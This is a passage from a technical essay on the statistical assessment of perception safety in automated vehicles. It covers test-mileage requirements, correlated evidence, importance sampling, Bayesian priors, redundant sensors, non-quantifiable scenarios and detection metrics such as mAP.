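Kalra and Paddock's figures cover all fatal risks together. A hypothetical example of a single scenario is a person in a wheelchair crossing an unlit road in heavy rain. If a car meets this scenario once in a million miles and its makers will tolerate one missed detection in 10,000 encounters, the rule requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 30 billion miles of driving. Ten thousand cars covering 60,000 miles a year each would need 50 years to drive that far.

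A strict tolerance is reasonable because a car may face hundreds of scenarios like this one. The tolerance allows one miss in 10 billion miles, and if every miss killed someone, this scenario alone would cause deaths at about 1% of the rate for human drivers. Relaxing the tolerance to one miss in 100 encounters would still require 300 million miles of driving, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure for all deaths.

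### Why more frames are not more evidence

A camera may record ten frames a second, and counting frames instead of encounters can hide dangerous failures. Suppose a test route passes 1,000 stop signs and the camera records 58 frames of each. One detector misses about three frames of every sign, scattered at random, and the car stops every time. Another detects 950 signs in every frame but misses the other 50 entirely, perhaps because they are faded, so the car drives through 50 junctions without stopping. Both detect the sign in 95% of frames, the share Hawkins's requirement specifies.

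If the frames were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 58 would be 0.05⁵⁸, or less than 1 in 10⁷⁵, but for the detector that misses faded signs, it is 1 in 20.

Statisticians account for related observations with an *effective sample size*. If there are *m* frames of each sign, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in frames of the same sign, then *N* frames are worth

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

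independent ones. When *ρ* is 1, the 58,000 frames are worth 1,000, one for each sign. When it is 0.5, they are worth about 1,970. A camera three times as fast would raise that only to about 1,990.

The errors repeat because a trained network always makes the same mistake on the same image. Its failures look random only because the inputs vary, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The failure probability is therefore the total probability of all the inputs on which the network is wrong:

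*P*(failure) = Σ *P*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

where *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network is wrong on input *x* and 0 if it is right. The formula depends on *P*(*x*), how often the road produces each input, so nobody can state a failure probability without assuming something about the road.

Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. The safety analysis limits its learned component to 2 failures in 10,000. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them show one. Suppose six are enough and the limit applies to each sign. If errors in the 12 images were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the limit. If the images always failed together, it could miss the sign in only 0.02%, which is about 600 times stricter.

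Whole encounters can be related too. If testers record all 30,000 wheelchair crossings in one city during one winter, many will involve the same streets, street lamps and models of wheelchair, so they will provide less evidence than 30,000 independent encounters would.

### Scenarios that nobody has met yet

Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that surprises on the road may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of all surprises comes from a great many types, each very rare. Developers who fix every surprise they meet could then make little progress, because the next one will probably be of a different type.

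Suppose that test cars meet one dangerous surprise every 100,000 miles, or 50 in 5 million miles, and that the developers fix the cause of each. If there are ten types of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles, the cars will probably have met them all, and the fixes will reduce the rate of surprises by about 99% on average. If there are 10,000 types, each occurring once in a billion miles, nearly all 50 surprises will be of different types, and fixing them will reduce the rate by about 0.5%. The number of surprises is the same in both cases, so the developers can't use it to tell which one they are in.

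The number of types seen exactly once can. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new type:

*P*(new type) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

*N* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. With ten types, usually none, or perhaps one, will appear exactly once in 50 surprises, so the estimate is close to zero. With 10,000 types, nearly all 50 surprises will be of types seen only once, so the estimate is close to 100%. A developer can calculate the estimate from a test log without knowing how many types exist.

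The estimate applies only to more driving of the same kind, so it does not cover driving in a new city. It also depends on how the developer sorts surprises into types, since "animal on the road" may count as one type or thirty. It predicts how often something new will turn up, but not how dangerous it will be. The log may also omit the people the car failed to notice.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that testing should cover ordinary driving as well as rare cases. They cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their conclusion seems right, although a crash report may describe conditions as normal when a reflection or a dark coat was unusual for the network.

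### The curse of rarity, and what an update does to old evidence

Safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, a problem for both training and testing that Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call the "curse of rarity". If only one mile in a million includes a wheelchair crossing in heavy rain, the other 999,999 provide very little information about that crossing. Distinguishing between versions of the crossing leaves even fewer examples of each. With four levels each of rain, light, clothing, distance and the walking direction of anyone nearby, there are 1,024 combinations. Even 30,000 encounters would average only 29 per combination, and they would not be spread evenly.

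All these calculations also assume that the detector stays the same. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so a new version may miss people the old one detected. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour so much that earlier evidence no longer represents it. If a company released a new version every month and did not count miles driven by earlier versions, it would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night to complete Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles before each release.

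Companies can recover some of this evidence by replaying recordings. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, recommends storing the sensor data from each experiment so that every new software version can process them. This works well for testing perception on its own, because every version receives the same images. But a replay can't show what the camera would have seen if the new version had braked earlier. And if developers have already used failures on a recording to improve the network, a clean replay of that recording doesn't count as fresh evidence, which is why the BMW paper recommends restricting developers' access to validation data.

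### Replacing miles with knowledge

Those who think the risk can be quantified have a good answer to the 30-billion-mile figure. The BMW paper points out that engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries study the parts of a system, measure what they can and calculate the rest. This lets them estimate a reactor's meltdown rate without waiting for meltdowns. The mileage figures apply to a car treated as a black box, but its makers know a great deal about what is inside.

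One saving comes from separating how often a scenario occurs from how often the car fails in it. Betschinske and colleagues write this as

*E*(hazardous behaviour) = *P*(hazardous behaviour | trigger) × *E*(trigger)

where the trigger is the condition that must be present for the failure to happen, and *E* is a rate per mile or per hour. Customers' existing cars could supply the rate of wheelchair crossings in heavy rain, and testers could stage the crossings on a track. Separate estimates at 97.5% confidence give at least 95% for the product. At ten minutes each, 30,000 staged crossings would take 5,000 hours. That is expensive, but it is possible, and 30 billion miles is not.

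In exchange, the manufacturer has to show that the staged crossings resemble real ones closely enough and occur in the right proportions. It must also count the real crossings reliably, which is hard if its sensors tend to miss wheelchairs in heavy rain.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* deliberately tests rare conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* on the road, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate from *n* tests is

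*μ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *e*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

where *e*(*xᵢ*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p*/*q* reduces the weight of failures in conditions that the testers made more common.

Suppose that one pedestrian crossing in 10,000 involves a dark coat against low sun, and that testers use this combination in half of 1,000 tests. The detector misses the person in 25 of those 500 tests and in none of the other 500. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated miss rate is 5 in a million. Testers sampling crossings at random would need about 200,000 to see one such miss on average.

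*Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, by Arief, Cen and colleagues, gives the strongest demonstration on a perception task. They tested a small traffic-sign classifier that was 98.7% accurate on a German benchmark. For each class of sign, they added random noise to every pixel of one image that the classifier recognised correctly. They wanted to estimate how often the noise would change the classifier's answer.

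Their method, Deep IS, first trains another neural network to predict which noisy images will cause errors. An optimisation program then searches for the most probable of these images, roughly those that need the least noise. Deep IS takes most of its samples near them and applies the correction. In the setting where errors were rarer, of the two tested, it needed 418,983 samples to estimate the error rate with a relative error of 10%. Ordinary random sampling needed 18,181,798, about 43 times as many, and the two estimates differed by 2%. An earlier method needed only 118,370 samples, but it produces only an upper limit on the error rate, which was 14 times too high.

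The saving was smaller for more frequent errors, where Deep IS needed about half as many samples as random sampling and gave an estimate 9% lower. The search also took 72 hours to find the first 100 of the most probable failures. There were many more, and sampling can underestimate the risk if it neglects them.

Arief and colleagues knew *p*(*x*) exactly because they had chosen the noise themselves, but nobody has such exact probabilities for rain, clothing and glare. In the dark-coat example, if the combination actually occurs in one crossing in 2,000, the true risk is five times the estimate, and no number of extra tests will reveal the mistake. The estimate also leaves out failures in conditions that the testers never generate. Deep IS shows that importance sampling can greatly reduce the computation needed for a calculation on image data, but it does not show that a manufacturer can supply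 the probabilities the calculation needs.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, outline a project, partly at Mercedes-Benz, to derive scenario probabilities from production cars. They say that how to represent correlations between scenario parameters is still an open research question. Ignoring these correlations can make a scenario seem rarer than it is. If glare affects 2% of driving and children are crossing in 1% of it, multiplying the two suggests that both happen together in 0.02% of driving. But children walk to school when the winter sun is low. If glare affects 10% of the times when children are crossing, the true figure is 0.1%. The project also concentrates on how road users move, so it provides little information about what they look like to a camera.

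Liu and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic and say that correcting for the sampling keeps the estimates unbiased. That applies only to the simulated traffic, so the accuracy of the estimates for real roads depends on how realistic the simulator is. They describe each test by the positions, speeds and headings of vehicles and by the actions of the traffic around the car. Their definition of behavioural safety covers decisions made by a car whose systems otherwise work, so perception failures, such as failing to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, would need other evidence.

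### Prior evidence

Bayesian statistics lets engineers use what they already know. They describe their initial uncertainty about a failure rate with a *prior* distribution, update it with test results and estimate the rate from the updated distribution. If earlier versions of a system have a good record, the prior can give more weight to low failure rates, and the new version needs less testing.

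With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the required distance without a failure is the same as under the zero-failure rule. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight near zero. At 95% confidence, it cuts the required distance from 3.0 divided by the acceptable failure rate to about 1.9 divided by that rate. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to about 176 million solely because of the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

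Real knowledge of a similar system could justify an informative prior. Suppose an earlier version drove 200 million miles without a death. If those miles count in full, the new version needs another 75 million. If they count for half, it needs 175 million. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for choosing the fraction, and recommend a flat prior until there is one. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that this discards useful evidence, but the fraction should depend on how much the update changed the network's mistakes, which the new test is meant to measure.

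### Three sensors that fail separately

Redundant sensors reduce the required testing the most. In an example from the BMW paper, a car brakes if at least two of its camera, radar and lidar detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The paper estimates each sensor's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The added 1 and 2 come from a flat prior, and they keep the estimate above zero for a sensor that has never failed.

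The system fails if at least two sensors do. If their failures are independent, the probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the combined system as a sealed box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so knowledge of the design saves a factor of 100. In the wheelchair scenario, the same reasoning would reduce 30,000 staged crossings to about 520 in which no sensor missed the person (the confidence for all three sensors together would be somewhat below 95%).

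However, even if the combined system never failed in those 1,000 encounters, they would show directly only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 also depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. There is reason to doubt this assumption because, according to the BMW paper, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. If both overlook the same person in one encounter in 2,000, the system fails about 45 times as often as estimated, and there is a 61% chance that 1,000 encounters will contain no such case.

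Engineers can make shared failures less likely. In BMW's example, each sensor's network is trained on separate data, and performance is measured separately for stationary objects. This removes some common causes of failure, but not gaps that all the datasets share. Statistical models can also include shared failures, but the BMW paper acknowledges that the models' parameters are difficult to estimate because the failures are so rare. Showing directly that shared failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 encounters, which is ten times the testing that the redundant design was meant to avoid.

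### BMW's risk budget

The BMW paper combines these methods into a full assessment. It aims to supply the component targets that, it argues, ISO/PAS 8800 wrongly assumes are already available. According to the paper, ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers of systems at Level 3 and above to divide the vehicle's acceptable risk among components, but is vague about how to do so and barely mentions the necessary simulation and sensitivity analysis. BMW proposes dividing the risk provisionally, measuring the components, calculating the vehicle's risk from the results, and repeating these steps until the total is acceptable.

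The published example uses invented numbers. Its acceptance criterion comes from human drivers, who cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The engineers divide this budget among hazardous scenarios. For a scenario that occurs suddenly, the injury rate is

*λ*(injury) = *λ*(scenario) × *P*(failure) × *P*(collision) × *P*(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding event has happened. One scenario is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which the car meets once in 50 hours. If the car fails to react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. With a budget of one death in a billion hours, the car may fail in at most 1 encounter in 2 million. Direct testing would take about 2 million successful trials, so the example relies on three voting sensors.

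Some rare scenarios need no perception target. The paper assumes one reported case in ten years of a tree falling on a German motorway, doubles the rate to be cautious, and assumes that the car never reacts. Even so, the calculated rate of severe injuries is 6 in 10 billion hours, or 0.4% of the total budget. Rarity therefore doesn't always prevent quantification, and if a scenario is rare enough and reliably counted, engineers can accept the risk without knowing how well the network recognises it.

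To get the detection distances for the blocked lane, the engineers stage 1,000 encounters with speeds, angles and positions that match data from customers' cars. They then fit a statistical model and simulate 100,000 encounters. The resulting rate is 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, about seven times the budget for all scenarios combined. A sensitivity analysis shows that high speed is the main cause, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane. Even if the injury rate were wrong by a factor of two, the original design would probably still be too dangerous and the speed limit would probably still be the right remedy.

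The paper says that the framework also supported the regulatory approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and that the system is performing within expectations in customers' cars. The limited ODD helps a great deal, because there are few pedestrians and the car usually follows another vehicle.

In the same year, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing test driving and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The BMW paper's method adds up the risks of the scenarios that engineers have identified, but the paper acknowledges that its authors know of no approach that can guarantee a complete list, even for a car in a traffic jam. Any scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however often customers encounter it.

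## Conceptual analysis: why some dangerous scenes cannot be given a number

To calculate a failure probability with Pai's formula, engineers need enough observations, an agreed description of the inputs and a rule for deciding when an output is wrong. A scene that lacks even one of these is a *non-quantifiable scenario*, meaning that nobody can state a defensible failure rate for it.

A scene in which a wheelchair user crosses an unlit road in heavy rain is hard to measure only because it is rare. Engineers can agree on what it contains and what the network should report, and with enough money they could stage the 30,000 crossings that the zero-failure rule requires. Staging more crossings would not solve the measurement problem for a costume nobody anticipated, or for a person when the camera sees only a sleeve.

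### A costume with no agreed parameters

On a carnival evening, a child crosses a side street wearing a cardboard box painted to look like a robot. The car's manufacturer wants to know how often its perception network fails to detect people in costumes. Its engineers plan to describe costumes by a few parameters, find out how common each type is, stage crossings in those proportions and count the failures.

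The plan fails at the choice of parameters. Height, colour, material, gait and how much of the body the costume covers could all matter, and the engineers don't know which of them affect the network. They can't borrow an accepted list either. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of corner cases, the unusual situations in which self-driving cars are likely to fail. It describes the research as fragmented, with no unified framework or standard benchmarks.

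Suppose the engineers choose one parameter, whether the costume hides the legs. In staged crossings, the network misses 1 in 1,000 people whose legs are visible and 1 in 5 whose legs are hidden. If 1% of costumes hide the legs, the overall miss rate is 0.3%. If 20% do, it is 4.1%, about 14 times as high. A count at one carnival would give the proportion only for that town and year, and a popular film could change it by the next. Staging more crossings would make the two miss rates more precise, but the engineers still would not know which proportion to use. And if the real cause of the misses is shiny fabric, the measured miss rates depend on how much of it the testers happened to bring.

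Police officers directing traffic cause similar difficulties. Regulations may define some of their signals, but officers also improvise, and nobody has a complete list of the gestures that a driver would understand.

### A figure with no clear correct output

A woman stands behind a parked van. As she moves towards the road, the camera captures an elbow, then a sleeve, then part of her coat. Testers can record this scene as often as they like, and it has an obvious parameter, the share of her body that is visible. They collect 100 frames in which that share is between 5% and 30%, and the network detects a person in 60 of them.

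This time the plan fails at labelling. If the labellers mark a person in every frame, the network has missed her in 40% of them. But suppose they are instructed to mark people only when at least 20% of the body is visible. Fifty frames qualify, and the network reports a person in 45 of these. The same output now has a miss rate of 10%, and the other 15 reports count as false detections.

The testers know the woman is there because they put her there, but this doesn't determine what the network should report. A network that reported a person behind every parked van would never miss her, but a car that relied on it could hardly drive down a city street. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that a single type of sensor may not be able to learn to detect a strongly hidden pedestrian. Testers could ask people what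 they see in each image, but people may disagree about whether a visible sleeve belongs to anyone. A careful driver would slow down without deciding, and a label that allows only "pedestrian" or nothing can't express that uncertainty.

Reflections can be just as hard to score. If the network draws a box around a pedestrian reflected in a shop window, the box is in the wrong place, but the warning may be useful if the real pedestrian is about to step into the road.

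### Training data in place of a definition

Both scenes would be easier to measure if someone could write down what a pedestrian looks like. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers need deep learning because nobody can do this well enough for a rule-based program to recognise every pedestrian.

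Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe the chosen datasets as an implicit specification. They also discuss the *semantic gap*, the difference between a system's intended behaviour, much of it unstated, and its written specification. For a pedestrian detector, the examples and the labelling instructions fill that gap.

A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data has the same omissions. Suppose developers collect 50,000 images and reserve 10,000 for testing. If they recorded them before electric scooters appeared on the roads, neither the training set nor the test set will show one. If five images show a scooter rider, the test set will contain one of them on average, and an error on that image will lower the share of correctly processed images by 0.01 percentage points. Abrecht and colleagues expect that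 a network trained without scooters will generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The prediction software could then predict walking pace for someone travelling at 20 km/h.

The labelling instructions can hide a failure even when the images contain the right people. Because the nuScenes detection task leaves out wheelchair users, a detector that misses all of them loses no points. Independent testers can add people the developers overlooked, but only if they think of them. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that two networks can perform equally well on the formula used in training and still have completely different weaknesses. The test set reveals the difference only if it contains images on which the two disagree.

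### Chance, missing knowledge and a missing part of the world

Engineers use the word "uncertainty" for several problems that need different remedies. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. *Aleatory* uncertainty is chance variation within a given model, such as whether the next road user will be a driver or a pedestrian. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a known gap in the engineers' knowledge, such as not knowing exactly how often the network confuses the two. *Ontological* uncertainty means that the model leaves out something relevant.

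Their example is a camera system whose developers expect only cars and pedestrians. An analyst adds a third category, "unknown", and assumes that 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown. In the invented performance figures, the system reports nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. The share of all objects that it fails to report is therefore

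0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.11

Unknown objects account for nearly two-thirds of this 11%. If they made up 1% of objects instead of 10%, the total would fall to about 5%. Tests on cars and pedestrians can improve the 4.5% figure, but the 10% and the 70% describe objects that nobody has identified, and using these numbers in the calculation doesn't make them reliable. Gansch and Adee include the category to acknowledge this gap in knowledge, and they recommend studying the road environment further to fill it.

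*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that the boundary between chance and missing knowledge depends on the model. If a model of missed pedestrians leaves out clothing, the effect of a dark coat counts as chance variation. If engineers add clothing to the model and measure its effect, they can explain some of that variation. Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about whether clothing, distance and light are the right variables.

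Burton and Herd ask when probability can be measured at all. They quote Dow's condition that "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty", along with the structure that generates those outcomes. They use Dow's levels of uncertainty to judge safety arguments. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, Level 1 would be the variation from frame to frame, and Level 2 the confidence interval around the detector's score. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, including whether German images can represent British roads. Level 4 concerns whether the engineers understand the underlying structure, for example whether rain, fog, glare and the other listed conditions are the ones that affect the detector.

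Burton and Herd place the incomplete understanding of what constitutes a pedestrian at Level 4, where they say reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible. A hundred thousand more images of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval at Level 2 but would not reduce the doubt at Level 4. They suggest restricting the environment, requiring the network to detect every obstacle whether or not it is human, and continuing to collect observations after release.

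The wheelchair crossing mainly reflects missing knowledge, and the unforeseen costume exposes a gap in the model. The sleeve behind the van doesn't fit any of the three kinds well. Engineers could know everything about that scene and still not have decided what the network should report. Burton and Herd count unresolved disagreements about acceptable behaviour among the causes of an inadequate specification, but more observations of the road won't resolve them.

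### The Bosch list of safety concerns

Willers and colleagues at Bosch listed nine problems that can make a learned perception component unsafe or make its safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen. They define a *safety concern* as the source of a functional insufficiency. For example, if a network's training data included no signs resembling a new kind of stop sign, the network may fail to recognise the new sign and the car may not stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the error does no harm.

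The list doesn't separate what engineers can measure from what they must argue, but its descriptions suggest the following division.

| Concern | What engineers can measure | What they must argue |
|---|---|---|
| **The open world** | | |
| Nobody can fully specify the ODD | How many listed conditions the data contain | The list includes every condition that matters |
| The data cover too little of the ODD | The number of examples of each listed condition | Situations missing from the data add little risk |
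| The world changes over time | Performance on newer recordings | Monitoring will catch the next change in time |
| **The data** | | |
| Test data are too close to training data | Near-identical images and shared locations | Developers have not tuned the network to the test |
| Labels are poor | Errors in a sample of labels | The instructions define the right answer |
| The data are biased | Miss rates for groups that have labels | No unlabelled group does worse |
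| Development data differ from data on the road | Differences between cameras or regions | The remaining differences don't matter |
| **The network** | | |
| Design choices have side effects | Results with and without each choice | No serious side effect has escaped the tests |
| Confidence scores are unreliable | How often detections with a given score are right | The scores still mean something for unfamiliar objects |
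| Small changes to an image alter the output | Results after selected changes | The selected changes represent those on the road |
| Nobody understands how the network reaches its output | Which pixels influence a result | Engineers understand the causes of its errors |
| **The evaluation** | | |
| Intention, specification and behaviour differ | Failures to meet written requirements | The requirements express what people intended |
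| Scores ignore danger | Misses weighted by distance or speed | The weights reflect possible harm |
| Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | Results for rare cases that someone has collected | The other cases add little risk |

Label errors, overlap between datasets and sensitivity to chosen image changes are the easiest concerns to measure. The incomplete specification and the mismatch with people's intentions depend most on argument, because measurement needs a stated standard and these concerns are about whether that standard is right.

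*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes using a perception system's uncertainty as a performance measure from which to define safety requirements. This is useful for familiar objects, because testers can check whether detections with a confidence score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. It is harder to apply to unfamiliar objects, because many networks calculate their scores with a formula called softmax, which divides a total of 1 among a fixed set of classes. If the classes are "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the network must divide the score for a child in a cardboard box among those three. Willers and colleagues add that common networks can produce arbitrarily high scores for inputs far from their training data, so the network could classify the child as a car with a score of 0.99.

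Even the safety-weighted scores in the table require judgement. Willers and colleagues point out that standard scores treat a pedestrian missed 500 metres away the same as one missed directly in front of the car. Giving the distant pedestrian less weight is clearly sensible, but someone must choose the weight for a person 60 metres away who may or may not cross.

Collecting rare cases is of limited help because a scene that looks unusual to a person may not be unusual for the network. People sort scenes by meaning, whereas the network responds to patterns in the pixels. A bizarre costume may therefore cause the network no trouble, while an ordinary coat in front of an ordinary wall may produce an unfamiliar pattern. Willers and colleagues conclude that engineers can hardly identify in advance which situations are rare and critical for the network.

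### Ratings without frequencies

Engineers can still rank dangers that they can't count. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) examines five weaknesses of the networks that process camera images: poor performance on unfamiliar data, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that people can't explain, physically implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It combines the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

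In the threat analysis, the researchers rate the impact and feasibility of each attack. They rate placing an unfamiliar object in front of a car as high impact, medium feasibility and high risk. They give the same ratings to a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road. They rate flickering lights that slow the perception software as a medium risk. They consider the safety impact of implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, fairly low, but the security risk higher.

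Attacks create another problem for failure rates. If children choose costumes without thinking about self-driving cars, a survey can estimate how common each costume is. But an attacker who learns that a cardboard box confuses the network will choose a cardboard box, so past frequencies no longer predict how often the car will encounter one. Rating an attack's feasibility does not require a frequency, but it does require a judgement about what attackers can do.

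The exposure ratings in the hazard analysis also depend on judgement. Someone rating exposure to conditions absent from the training data must estimate how often the car will meet conditions that may not be on any list. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and qualitative and that they used neither incident data nor a panel of experts. The analysis can help a manufacturer decide which weaknesses to investigate first, but nobody can convert a rating of "high" into misses per million kilometres.

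The ratings in ISO 26262 are meant for malfunctions. Applying them to a functional insufficiency does not supply the evidence that ISO 21448 requires for residual risk.

### "Not yet parameterised"

Supporters of quantification can object that a "non-quantifiable" scene is one that nobody has described properly yet. Electric scooters, for example, were once unknown, but some datasets now give them their own category. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) presents a method for this kind of learning, in which engineers add a new triggering condition and estimate its effect when observations don't fit the existing model. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Putze, Westhofen and colleagues aim to divide the total risk into well-defined parts so that manufacturers can validate it quantitatively.

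The objection is persuasive for the child in the box. After one missed detection, testers can add box costumes to their list. They can also follow Burton and Herd's suggestion and require the network to report any obstacle, whatever its label. The child then counts as detected if the network reports something of her size in the right place, and that test needs no list of costumes. But the broader requirement has unclear cases of its own, such as steam from a manhole or an empty carrier bag, and someone must decide whether the car should brake for them.

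Those who doubt the list can ever be complete reply that every new version leaves something out. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that anything physically possible can happen on the road, so every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is inherently wrong. The lists also grow quickly. Adding a costume parameter with four levels to Hawkins's 1,728 combinations would produce 6,912, each needing a frequency, and would still leave out a man carrying a mattress. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) makes the related complaint that many approaches leave crucial parts of validation open, including some announced as "the solution".

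This reply shows that the list will always be incomplete, but not that what it omits is dangerous. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* accepts that engineers can identify the relevant conditions on motorways with high confidence, and says that the chance of meeting unknown ones is considerably greater in cities. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* similarly treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model as matters of degree. A manufacturer can reduce what the list omits by restricting the ODD. It can also use Good's rule to estimate how often new types of surprise will appear, although no log of surprises from before electric scooters appeared could have predicted the scooters.

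More parameters don't help with the woman whose sleeve is visible behind the van, because the testers already know how much of her is visible. They need a decision about how much of a person must be visible before the network has to report them. If the manufacturer sets this threshold at 20%, the miss rate is 10%, and anyone with the same images can reproduce it. At a threshold of 5%, the miss rate is 40%. An assessor who receives either figure also needs to know the threshold and why the manufacturer chose it.

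## Tests on recorded images: what the scores measure and what counts as a pass

Once a manufacturer has decided how much of a person must be visible before the network has to report them, its engineers can run the network on stored images and count the errors. They don't need to drive a car, and they can repeat the test on the same images every time they retrain the network. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides such a test into four parts: a scenario, a reference that gives the true state of the scene, a metric that compares the output with the reference, and a criterion that the result must meet. For labelled images, the *test oracle*, which decides whether an output is right or wrong, is the label plus a rule for how closely the network's box must match it.

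Standards give little guidance on what counts as a pass. The version of UL 4600 that Hoss and colleagues reviewed calls for manufacturers to report at least the rates of missed and false detections, but doesn't prescribe how to run the tests, so manufacturers have to choose both a score and a pass mark.

### How a score is built

Most benchmarks count a detection as correct if its intersection over union with the labelled box reaches 0.5 or 0.7, according to Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*. If *TP* is the number of correct detections, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number of missed objects, then

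precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Precision is the share of the network's detections that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the network detects. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Both depend on the confidence threshold. To avoid choosing one, testers rank all detections by confidence, lower the threshold past them one at a time and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve is the *average precision* for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes:

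AP = ∫ *P*(*R*) d*R*, with *R* running from 0 to 1

mAP = (1/*N*) Σ AP*c*

where *P*(*R*) is the precision at recall *R*, *N* is the number of classes and AP*c* is the average precision for class *c*.

A mAP score can depend more on the overlap rule than on the detector. Suppose a network finds every object, reports nothing false and draws every box with an overlap of 0.68. Its mAP is 1.0 if the rule requires an overlap of 0.5, and 0 if it requires 0.7. Another common version of mAP averages the results for ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and the same network scores 0.4 on it. A pass threshold such as the 0.90 in Hawkins's stop-sign example means little unless the overlap rule is also stated.

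Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on which pedestrians the network misses. Suppose ten pedestrians appear in a test, and two detectors each report nine correct boxes and one false box, which has the lowest confidence. Precision, recall and average precision are all 0.9 for both detectors, but one misses a man on the far pavement 70 metres away and the other misses a woman in the car's lane 12 metres ahead. If the false box had the highest confidence instead, average precision would fall to 0.81, although the missed pedestrian would be in no more danger.

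Gamerdinger and colleagues constructed a case like this from DeepAccident, a dataset for accident prediction. A car approaches a junction while another car comes from the left on a collision course. The detector misses the second car but detects enough others to keep the F1 score between 0.76 and 0.93. Their proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the two cars get closer. They used a statistical model of a sensor as the detector, so they could create dangerous misses deliberately. The example shows that F1 can stay high despite a miss that leads to a crash, but not how often real detectors make such misses.

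### A pass mark derived from a safety target

An average over all confidence thresholds is also of limited use to a safety analysis, because a car runs at only one threshold. The aircraft example from Pai shows how a target can be derived from a safety analysis. The pilot remains the main safeguard against driving past a no-entry sign, so losing the automatic warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours. The analysis assigns part of that allowance to missed signs, 4 in 10,000 flights, and halves it to 2 in 10,000 for each sign because an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight.

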